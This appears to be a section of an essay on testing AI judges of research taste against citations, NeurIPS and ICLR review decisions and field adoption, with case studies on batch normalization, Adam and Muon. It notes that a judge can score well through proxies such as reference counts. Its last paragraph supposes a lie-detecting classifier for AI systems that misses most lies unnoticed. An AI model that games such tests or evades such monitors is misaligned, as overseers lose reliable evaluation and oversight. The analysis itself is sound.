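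An author's reputation can affect how often a paper is cited, even when the work is shared. Merton's "Matthew effect" is the tendency of eminent scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, named after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. He cites two papers that the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby planned, carried out and wrote together, and published back to back in the same journal. The one with Hubby as senior author received about 310 citations, and the one with Lewontin about 525. Both men attributed the difference to Lewontin's greater fame among population geneticists. But Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's reported the results of applying it to natural populations, so some readers may have had more use for the results.

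Papers that introduce methods often have an advantage, because researchers who disagree on other questions may use the same technique, dataset or software and cite the paper that introduced it. Surveys collect citations because researchers can cite one instead of a dozen separate papers. A good dataset is a real contribution, so these citations aren't unfair. But a judge can score well on a citation-based test by learning that datasets and surveys tend to get more citations than single experiments, without being able to tell a good experiment from a bad one.

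### What matching by field and date removes

Tong and colleagues pair papers by field and period, which removes the advantage older papers get from having had more time to collect citations. It also removes most differences between fields in growth and reference-list length. Without such matching, a judge could score well just by preferring cell biology papers to pure mathematics papers, because cell biology papers are cited more.

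Matching papers by field still leaves differences within each field. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, grouped 661,643 research articles published in 2001, excluding reviews, into 251 subject categories and examined which were among the most cited 1 per cent in their category after 15 years. They estimated that a paper with twice as many references as another had about 2.3 times the odds of being in that group, and one with twice as many authors about 1.5 times. Larger teams may do better work, and longer reference lists may go with more substantial papers. But a judge could use either number to predict citations without understanding the research.

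A broad category such as machine learning contains both crowded and quiet topics, so matching papers by category doesn't separate them. Comparing papers only within a topic would, but then the test couldn't show whether the judge would have avoided the topic altogether, which is the most important choice in strategic taste. Similarly, a judge that could tell that a whole field or line of research was a dead end would get no credit for it, because every comparison would be between two papers from inside it.

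### Novel papers at short and long horizons

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan mainly wanted to know whether short citation windows put unusual work at a disadvantage. To measure novelty, they took every pair of journals in a paper's reference list and checked whether any earlier paper since 1980 had cited the two together. New pairs counted for more when the journals had little in common. They found no new pairs in 89 per cent of papers, and called a paper highly novel if it scored in the top 1 per cent of its field. One highly novel paper showed that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts directly on an enzyme that helps switch genes on and off. It was the first to cite *Gene Expression* and the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry* together.

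Novelty looked like a disadvantage in early citation counts and an advantage in later ones. By the end of the calendar year of publication, a highly novel paper had 27 per cent lower odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent in its field than a comparable paper with no new pairs. Its odds were still 25 per cent lower by the end of the following year, not clearly different in the third year, and 15 per cent higher in the fourth. The advantage grew to 43 per cent after ten years and 57 per cent after fifteen. Moderately novel papers had no clear advantage until the ninth year.

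The 12-month horizon for papers A and B and TastyBench's 15-month horizon both fall in the period when novelty counts against a paper.

Part of the delay arose because citations came from other fields, where researchers take longer to come across a paper. After 15 years, highly novel papers had 95 per cent higher odds of being among the most cited by other fields. In their own fields, they were at a disadvantage for the first seven years and had no clear advantage after 15. Journal placement may also add to the delay, since highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17 per cent lower than those of journals publishing comparable papers. However, novel papers in leading journals also gained recognition late.

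Wang, Veugelers and Stephan had no independent measure of quality, so they can't rule out that the novel papers were worse and that early readers noticed. But they point out that poor quality would not explain why these papers did so well later. Novelty was also risky, since highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the least cited tenth of their field. Unusual reference lists are only one sign of originality, and a measure based on them would miss a new instrument or an unexpected observation.

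The most successful papers may also need a good deal of convention. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, a study of 17.9 million papers, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) found that papers combining mostly conventional groupings of earlier work with a few unusual ones were twice as likely to be highly cited.

### Papers that wait decades

Some papers go almost unnoticed for years and then become widely cited. Bibliometricians (researchers who study publication records) call this delayed recognition, and call the papers "Sleeping Beauties". Earlier studies found few of them, but used cut-offs for how long a paper must be ignored and how many citations it must then receive. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) avoid these cut-offs by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient *B*.

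To calculate it, plot a paper's citations in each year and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. For each year up to that peak, take the height of the line minus the actual citations, and divide by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. *B* is the sum of the results:

*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ)

where *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and ℓₜ is the height of the line.

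Suppose a paper has no citations until its seventh year, when it gets 14. The line rises by 2 a year, reaching 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 in the first six years, and these add up to a *B* of 42. If the paper had received 2 citations in each of those six years, the gaps would be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Dividing each gap by that year's 2 citations and adding the results gives a *B* of 15. A paper whose citations rise steadily to their peak, or peak in the year of publication, scores zero.

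Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for more than 22 million papers with at least one citation. A score of 33.21 was enough to put a paper in the top 1 per cent, so the invented paper that waited seven years would qualify. One of the highest scores, 2,258, belonged to a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete, whose citations began to rise sharply in 1994. There was no natural gap between such extreme cases and ordinary papers. Chance does not seem to explain the highest scores. When the researchers shuffled citations at random among physics papers, without letting any paper cite a later one, no paper scored above 30, whereas one 1951 physics paper scored 1,722 with its real citations.

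They conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional, while *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls it more or less rare. The two descriptions can be reconciled, because 1 per cent of 22 million papers is 220,000, yet the great majority of papers have low scores. Delayed recognition would change few of the answers in a test made up of randomly chosen pairs of papers. It matters more for the papers that are eventually cited most. Wang, Song and Barabási found that early citations correlate with long-term citations for most papers, but not for these.

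Recognition often comes from outside a paper's own field. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest *B* scores, about 80 per cent received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated *B* separately from citations in papers and citations in patents. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.09, so scientists and inventors mostly rediscovered different papers late.

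A longer horizon would catch more of these cases, but most neglected papers stay neglected. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, recalls his earlier finding that a paper's chance of awakening falls rapidly the longer it goes almost uncited. A longer wait also leaves more time for unpredictable events. In 1977 the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published a study of conflict in a small group, which hardly anyone cited for about 30 years. Then two network scientists, Girvan and Newman, used his record of the group's friendships to test a method for finding communities in networks, and the record became a standard benchmark. A judge who passed over the paper in 1977 would be wrong by today's citation counts, but could hardly have foreseen its use in a field that did not yet exist.

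## How acceptance decisions are made and how far they repeat

Citations take years to accumulate, but a conference decision on a paper takes only months. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, closed its 2021 submissions on 28 May and told authors the results on 28 September. The people deciding have also agreed to read and judge the paper, which isn't true of everyone who cites it.

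### From reviews to a decision

Three or four reviewers usually read each submission without knowing who wrote it. Each gives comments and an overall score. At NeurIPS in 2021, scores ran from 1, for a trivial or wrong paper, to 10, for a seminal one, with 6 for a paper just above the acceptance threshold. The authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their scores. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, then recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare recommendations across batches and help the program chairs, who run the process, make the final decisions.

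Review scores don't settle whether a paper is accepted. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes how the chairs accepted some papers despite reviewers' dislike because an area chair argued for them, and rejected some high-scoring papers after an area chair found serious problems that the reviewers had missed. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion. *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience* recounts how an area chair recommended four papers for acceptance and the more senior chairs accepted only two. An answer key built from review scores can therefore differ from one built from decisions on the same papers.

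### What reviewers can check

A reviewer can judge whether a paper is clear, whether earlier work already did the same thing, and whether the experiments, as described, support the conclusions. Reviewers rarely rerun the experiments and may not read everything. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) expected reviewers to read the body of each paper but not necessarily the appendices. It also cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw.

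Reviewers of the hypothetical paper A could ask whether its classifier detects lies or only certain phrasings, and could request another experiment. They would still have to trust the reported result, and they could not test the classifier on models that did not exist yet.

In 2014, NeurIPS instructed reviewers to assess papers on quality, clarity, originality and significance. To judge significance, they had to consider whether other people were likely to use the ideas or build on them. An acceptance decision therefore combines a handful of people's forecasts of citations and adoption with their views on whether the work is sound.

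### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about 10 per cent of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random, to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, when the conference received 9,122 submissions. Each copy of a duplicated paper had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, and none of them knew that a second copy existed.

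| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If the 2021 committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1 per cent of them. Reviewing the papers reduced that disagreement by only about a third. The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

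Many of the disagreements were mild. Area chairs could note that a recommendation might go either way, and if those cases count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0 per cent. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed chairs the other committee's reviews for papers on which the two had disagreed. In 48 per cent of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 per cent, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7 per cent, the chair thought the other committee had been right. In some cases, though, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

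In the 2021 experiment, some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy seemed more likely to succeed, which may have raised the rate of disagreement. Withdrawals lowered it, because the 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those 118, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6 per cent (Huang, 2026, *The Review Lottery*).

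According to Huang, these two experiments are still the only direct measurements of this kind. As an easier substitute, Huang used ICLR's public scores for 2017 to 2025 to estimate how much reviewers vary, then simulated pairs of committees. The paired committees disagreed on roughly 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The true rate may be higher, because when Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, simulated committees of four reviewers disagreed on 21.9 per cent of papers and the real committees on 26.6 per cent.

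### A ceiling on predicting decisions

If a second committee can't reproduce a decision, no judge should be expected to predict it every time. A rough noise ceiling follows from the rate of disagreement, *d*. Suppose that every paper has a right decision and that each committee gets it wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other. The committees disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

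2*e*(1 − *e*) = *d*, which gives *e* = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*))/2

With *d* at 0.23, *e* is about 0.13, so a judge that always knew the right decision would match a committee's actual decision about 87 per cent of the time. Leaving out the withdrawn papers raises *d* to 0.266 and lowers this ceiling to about 84 per cent.

This calculation is crude because it assumes that every paper has the same chance of a wrong decision. Combined with the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7 per cent, it implies that only 13 per cent of the papers deserved acceptance and that about half of the acceptances were mistakes. A more realistic model gives each paper its own probability of acceptance, near zero for a hopeless paper and near one half for a borderline one. The best possible judge then predicts the more likely outcome for each paper.

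Under that assumption, a disagreement rate of 23 per cent is compatible with any ceiling on accuracy from 77 to 87 per cent. The ceiling is 87 per cent only if all papers are equally predictable. It would be 77 per cent if, for example, 54 per cent of papers were certain to be rejected and the other 46 per cent were coin tosses. Two committees would then disagree on half of the coin tosses, or 23 per cent of all papers, and each would accept about 23 per cent, almost exactly the actual rate. The best judge would be right about every certain rejection and half of the coin tosses, which is 77 per cent of all papers. It is implausible that every accepted paper was a coin toss, but the counts of accepted and rejected papers can't rule it out.

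A program that answered "reject" every time would also have scored 77 per cent on these papers. A judge that scored 80 per cent would be only three points ahead, though that may be close to the best score anyone could get.

The baseline also depends on which papers the test includes. ICLR (2026) reports that 27.4 per cent of the 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 conference were accepted. Authors withdrew 5,042 of those submissions, and the organisers rejected another 779 without full review and accepted 39 per cent of the rest. Always answering "reject" would be correct for 73 per cent of all valid submissions, but for only 61 per cent if the test leaves out the withdrawn papers and those rejected without full review.

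Testers can avoid this problem by asking which of two papers did better, as Tong and colleagues did with pairs of ICLR submissions, but pairs have a noise ceiling too. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586. If scores follow a bell curve, two committees with a correlation of *r* put a random pair of papers in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, here about 70 per cent. Suppose also that each committee's average is a shared view plus independent noise. The scores of a judge that knew the shared view perfectly would then have a correlation of √0.586, or 0.77, with either committee's, and would match its order for 78 per cent of random pairs. Choosing pairs with a wide gap in scores raises this ceiling, so a pairwise accuracy means little unless the tester also reports how far apart the papers were.

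These are all ceilings on how well a judge can predict a committee's decisions. Two committees from the same field may share errors, so the ceilings don't show how well a committee recognises quality.

### Noisy reviewers and stable venues

Individual reviewers agree much less than committees do. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies of peer review that found an average kappa of 0.17. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

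kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each accept half of all papers, they will agree on 50 per cent of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on 58.5 per cent. By the same formula, the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 had a kappa of about 0.34. Grant reviewers can agree even less. Chemistry World's *Experimenting with better ways to assess researchers* describes a study in which 43 reviewers assessed the same 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications.

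Haste and inexperience probably explain only part of this. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a statistical model to the 2014 scores and corrected for how harshly each reviewer marked. They attributed about half of the remaining variation to opinions that other reviewers of the paper didn't share. Co-authors also disagree about their own work. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a survey of NeurIPS authors in which co-authors ranked their joint papers and disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Authors also seem to expect inconsistent scores. For *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), researchers asked authors how likely their lowest-ranked paper was to get an average score at least as high as their highest-ranked paper's. More than half put the chance at 40 per cent or higher.

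Averaging scores from more reviewers makes the result more repeatable. If any two reviewers' scores have a correlation of *r*, the average scores of two panels of *k* reviewers have a correlation of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), provided that the reviewers' individual quirks are unrelated. Huang estimates from the 2021 experiment that *r* is about 0.26 if each panel had four reviewers. Panels of 12 would then have a correlation of about 0.81.

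Gong and colleagues use a version of this argument to defend publication records as a source of answers. They argue that individual reviewers are noisy, but that over decades a field's institutions combine thousands of reviewers' judgments into a consistent ranking of journals. They fine-tuned language models to predict a journal's tier from a short description of a paper's idea, which could work only if the tiers followed a learnable pattern.

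The argument works better for venues than for single papers. A journal's standing reflects thousands of decisions, and luck largely cancels out across them. A single paper's acceptance depends on an editor and a few reviewers, so the hierarchy of journals can be stable even when individual placements are close to arbitrary. Random errors like these do little harm in a large test, but preferences that reviewers share can distort it. If most reviewers in a field distrust an unfamiliar method, papers that use it will end up in lower-tier journals year after year, and this bias will make the ranking more consistent.

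Cortes and Lawrence make the same point by imagining a conference that accepts the papers with the most references. Its committees would always agree, but their decisions would be bad. Cortes and Lawrence even see some value in inconsistency, because if committees are going to make mistakes, varied mistakes at least keep any one kind of paper from being rejected every time. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models can agree with each other more than human committees do, but this agreement doesn't show that their decisions are better.

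### Whether review scores predict citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other papers had cited the submissions. They used the logarithm of citations because a few papers had very high counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. They concluded that, as measured by later citations, the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

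Part of the contrast could come from selection. Accepted papers mostly had high scores, and a measure predicts less well within a narrow range. The rejected papers that could be traced may also differ from the 584 that couldn't. Pooling accepted and rejected papers gives an apparently strong correlation, but some of it may be an effect of acceptance itself, because accepted papers came out earlier and had the conference's publicity.

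Other scores on the review form predicted citations slightly better. In 2014, reviewers said whether each paper might have a major impact, and among accepted papers their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing explains this, since it makes a paper easier both to review and to cite. An AI judge that reads only titles and abstracts could detect the same clarity.

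Medical journals' decisions seem to predict citations better on average, but these journals too have rejected the papers that were later cited most. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading journals, which accepted 62 of them. Other journals later published 757 of the 946 rejected manuscripts, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014). Siler and colleagues conclude that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions, but by this they mean decisions that matched later citations, so the study compares one form of reception with another. The three journals also rejected the 14 manuscripts that later collected the most citations, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers, though some of those papers may have suited a specialist journal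 better.

Machine learning conferences have also rejected influential papers. The most cited of the rejected 2014 papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. In 2013, ICLR rejected the first paper on word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers. Ten years later, NeurIPS gave its Test of Time award to a follow-up paper. In 2024, ICLR rejected Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, although other groups were already building on it.

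People remember these rejections because the papers became famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often reviewers overlook influential work. They also don't prove that the reviewers were wrong at the time. Authors often improve a paper after a rejection, and a reviewer can fairly object to missing experiments even when the idea is good. But a judge that backed word2vec in 2013 would be marked wrong if scored against ICLR's decision and right if scored against the citation count.

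## What adoption by a field shows

Groups were already building on Mamba when ICLR rejected it. Their adoption may have been better evidence of its quality than the reviewers' scores, because these groups stood to lose something if the method failed. Citing a paper takes a line of text and reviewing one takes a few hours, but a team that adopts a training method may commit months of computing to it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, made up over 95 per cent of the cost of training DeepSeek V3. A developer that chose a bad method for that stage would waste most of its training budget, so it would probably notice the mistake.

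People use adoption to argue that a method works, that it works better than the alternatives, and that its inventors have correctly explained why. The risk of wasting money mainly gives teams a reason to check whether the method works. A team learns whether an alternative would have done better only if it tries both, and it may never learn whether the explanation is true, because the method performs the same whatever its users believe.

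### Ways of counting users

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use in released models | A developer trusted the method in a real training run | Developers copy earlier designs, so one decision can count many times |
| Downloads | Somebody, or some program, fetched the code | Automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, often as part of other software |
| Stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Somebody clicked a button to bookmark or endorse a project | A star costs nothing to give, and project owners can buy them |
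| Leaderboard entries | Somebody submitted a result | Entrants tune their methods to the leaderboard's metric, which may leave out costs that matter to users |
| Use by AI laboratories | Skilled teams with large budgets chose the method | Many laboratories keep their methods secret |

GitHub stars are the weakest of these measures, because people can star a project without using its code. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) analyses 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts linked to suspected fake-star campaigns.

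Use by leading laboratories is more convincing but harder to observe. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) reports that developers of recent open models have switched to Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). This evidence covers only large open models whose developers disclosed how they trained them. If a secretive laboratory tried Muon and dropped it, nobody outside would know.

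### Batch normalization: a useful method with a doubtful explanation

A neural network passes numbers, called activations, through a series of layers, and training adjusts all the layers at once. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) argued that this slows learning because each layer has to adapt to inputs whose distribution shifts as the earlier layers change. They called this problem internal covariate shift.

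Their remedy uses the fact that networks train on small batches of examples. For each activation *x*, the network calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ across the batch, then replaces *x* with

γ(*x* − μ)/σ + δ

where γ and δ are numbers that the network learns. Suppose an activation takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 in a batch of four. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so before the rescaling by γ and δ the new values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an earlier layer changed so that the raw values became 20, 40, 60 and 80, the normalized values would stay the same.

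Ioffe and Szegedy used batch normalization to match the accuracy of a leading image classifier in one-fourteenth of the training steps. According to IEEE's *Batch normalization*, the technique became one of the most widely adopted components in deep learning within a year, and it remains standard in convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by training image classifiers with batch normalization and adding random noise after each normalization. The noise's mean and variance changed at every step, so the layers received less stable inputs than in a network without batch normalization. If stability explained the method's success, its advantage should have disappeared. Instead, the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization,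 and much better than the one without it. The same amount of noise stopped the network without batch normalization from training at all.

They also defined internal covariate shift more broadly, as how much the best direction for adjusting a layer changes after the earlier layers are updated. Batch normalization often increased this shift. They proposed that the method helps by smoothing the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so that a direction that looks good at one point stays good for longer. Other ways of normalizing activations gave similar benefits without stabilizing the distributions.

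These results are strong evidence against the original account, but they don't quite refute it. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) points out that the account's proponents never defined internal covariate shift precisely, which makes the idea hard to falsify.

ICML gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time award in July 2025. The award page reprints their original abstract, including the disputed explanation. A talk listed with that abstract, ICML's *Batch Normalization* (2025), is subtitled "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected", so the dispute may still have come up at the conference.

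Batch normalization's wide use is good evidence that it works, weaker evidence that it beats other kinds of normalization, and almost no evidence that Ioffe and Szegedy were right about why it works. In a test scored by adoption, a judge who backed the paper in 2015 because its explanation, internal covariate shift, sounded convincing would score higher than one who recognized that the explanation was flawed and so expected the method to fail.

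### Adam: a useful method with a faulty proof

At each training step, a program calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same step size for every parameter. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an optimizer that adapts the step size to each parameter's recent gradients. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square:

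*m*ₜ = β₁*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)*g*ₜ

*v*ₜ = β₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)*g*ₜ²

It then subtracts α*m*ₜ/√*v*ₜ from the parameter, where α sets the overall step size. Values of β₁ and β₂ close to 1 give older values more weight in the averages.

Kingma and Ba also offered a proof for convex problems, in which any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. It implied that Adam's average loss would approach that of the best fixed choice of parameters. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found an error in the proof, which assumes that α/√*v*ₜ never increases. Old gradients count for less and less in *v*ₜ, so when small gradients follow a large one, *v*ₜ falls and the steps get bigger.

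Their counterexample has one parameter, *x*, between −1 and 1. The loss is *Cx* on every third step and −*x* on the other two, where *C* is greater than 2. If *C* is 3, the losses over three steps add up to *x*, so the best value of *x* is −1. Reddi and colleagues set β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + *C*²), here 0.1. Once the averages settle into a cycle, √*v* is about 2.86 when the gradient is 3, then 1.31 and 1.04 on the two steps when it is −1. Adam therefore moves *x* down by 1.05α, then up by 0.76α and 0.97α. Every three steps move *x* up by about 0.68α in total, until it reaches 1, the worst value.

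Practitioners usually set β₂ to about 0.999, which would avoid the trap in this example because √*v* would barely change during a cycle. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ in the usual range, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails to converge to the best solution. They proposed a variant, AMSGrad, which prevents the growing steps by dividing by the largest *v* so far. In their preliminary experiments it did as well as Adam or better. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) later defended the original algorithm. The two results are compatible, because Reddi and colleagues choose a problem after fixing the settings, whereas a user can choose settings to suit the problem.

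The error did little to slow Adam's spread. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) still calls it the de facto choice for large-scale training. ICLR gave the Adam paper its Test of Time award the same year, citing its wide adoption and practical success without mentioning the proof. That seems reasonable, since even a correct proof about convex problems would have guaranteed little about neural networks, whose loss is not convex. The pattern may be repeating with Muon, since Apte gives a counterexample to a published convergence guarantee for that optimizer too.

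Adam's popularity doesn't show that it is the best optimizer in every setting. *When Can You Get Away with Low Memory Adam?* (2025) cites work in which SGD did about as well as Adam on image classification but worse on language, and lists several competing explanations for the difference. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that even on language, SGD caught up as batches got smaller.

### Popular and unpopular methods under equal conditions

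Controlled comparisons can show whether the field's choices were good. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer, few of which had been widely adopted. They implemented every change in one codebase, with the same settings and models of about 223 million parameters, and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. To check for mistakes, they contacted the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct.

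They also treated low adoption as evidence, arguing that people would have adopted the changes more widely if the changes transferred easily. Using that argument here would be circular, since the question is what adoption shows, but their experiments support the same conclusion independently. Two of the changes that did help, the activation function SwiGLU and RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization, have since become part of the standard design. In this case the field's choices agree fairly well with the controlled tests, although the study may have influenced some of those choices.

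Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 later changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times to see how much scores varied by chance. By the usual statistical threshold, six changes helped, six did harm and seven made no clear difference. With 19 comparisons, some changes can appear to help by chance, and only two improvements remained after a correction for this. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, had raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by 0.9 percentage points. Both studies kept the settings fixed, which puts methods that need different settings at a disadvantage.

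Papers proposing new optimizers often have the opposite bias, because their authors tune the new method more carefully than the old one. Wen and colleagues examined claims that various optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, a widely used version of Adam. They found that adjusting only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe could double its speed on a small model. An optimizer no better than well-tuned AdamW could therefore have looked twice as fast as AdamW run with the original recipe.

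They tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care and measured speed by the amount of training data needed to reach a given loss. A speedup of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 14 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to match what a rival achieves with 10 billion. No optimizer did better than about 1.4 on models with 0.1 billion parameters, and at 1.2 billion the best reached only about 1.1, with no improvement on downstream benchmarks. They extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Developers had mostly stayed with AdamW until then, and the results suggested that this was the right choice. The main exception was the model Kimi K2, which used a version of Muon.

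By July 2026, however, Apte could list GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which have between 355 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, as models trained mainly with Muon. A test of research judgment that scored predictions by adoption would probably have marked a prediction of Muon's success wrong in September 2025 and right a year later.

Newer experiments leave the comparison between Muon and AdamW unsettled. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept the overall size of each weight matrix fixed during training. With this change, Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters was 20 to 30 per cent instead of about 10. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared the two optimizers on much smaller models. Muon did better in every test when both optimizers were given equal data. With equal training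 time, AdamW did 3 to 7 per cent better on language, while Muon did about 20 per cent better on images.

Laboratories may know something that these public tests can't show. The three models on Apte's list trained on roughly 480 to 700 tokens per active parameter (a parameter that the model uses for a given token), whereas the 1.2-billion-parameter models in the 2025 comparison trained on at most about 160 tokens per parameter. But the three laboratories read one another's reports, so their choices don't count as three independent experiments.

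### Hardware, defaults and code

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models. Chip designers optimize for Transformers, which could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, even if they would be better in the long run.

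Hardware can affect the comparisons themselves. Another group benchmarked optimizers in 2025 and found that two other methods beat Muon. Wen and colleagues suspect that this was largely due to batch size. The other group used smaller batches, which suited its few graphics chips, while Wen's group used larger ones to make full use of 128 Google chips. Each group may have been right about which optimizer worked best on its own machines.

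Adoption also depends on software. In tests by Akhtar and colleagues, Muon processed data at only 34 to 47 per cent of AdamW's speed, and they warn that faster code could change the result. An idea might therefore spread after an engineer writes a better implementation, even though the idea itself has not changed. The public leaderboard that Wen and colleagues used in 2026 does not show such differences in speed, because it ranks optimizers by number of training steps, however long each step takes.

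Defaults save work, which matters when a team has little time for tuning. To simulate this, Akhtar and colleagues picked one of 23 candidate settings at random. On average, the result was 7.5 per cent worse than the best setting for AdamW and 13.7 per cent worse for Muon. With ten tries, both were within 1 per cent of their best. A team with time for only one attempt therefore has good reason to prefer AdamW, even if Muon would do better after careful tuning.

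Compatibility helps a new method get past this barrier. Apte explains that after a simple rescaling, Muon can use the same learning rate as AdamW, which still handles some of the model's parameters. Developers could therefore adopt Muon without redesigning the rest of their training setup. This ease of use benefits developers, but it doesn't make the underlying idea more likely to be correct.

### When users can't see a method fail

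Adoption is informative about optimizers largely because a bad one usually produces a high loss within hours or days. Some drawbacks may appear only later. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better than those pretrained with Muon after fine-tuning, a later stage of training for particular tasks. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports the reverse for models of 1.2 billion parameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, its best result was 33.8 per cent after pretraining with Muon and 27.8 per cent after pretraining with AdamW. The two studies may have covered different ranges of data and model size. A developer who looked only at pretraining loss would not see how the choice of optimizer affects results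 after fine-tuning.

The part of a safety method's performance that users can't see may matter most. Suppose that 50 companies install the lie-detecting classifier from the invented paper A. They will quickly notice if it slows their systems or raises many false alarms, but they won't notice a lie it misses unless they find out the truth some other way. Companies would then tend to keep detectors that are fast and rarely raise an alarm, which could include a detector that misses most lies.

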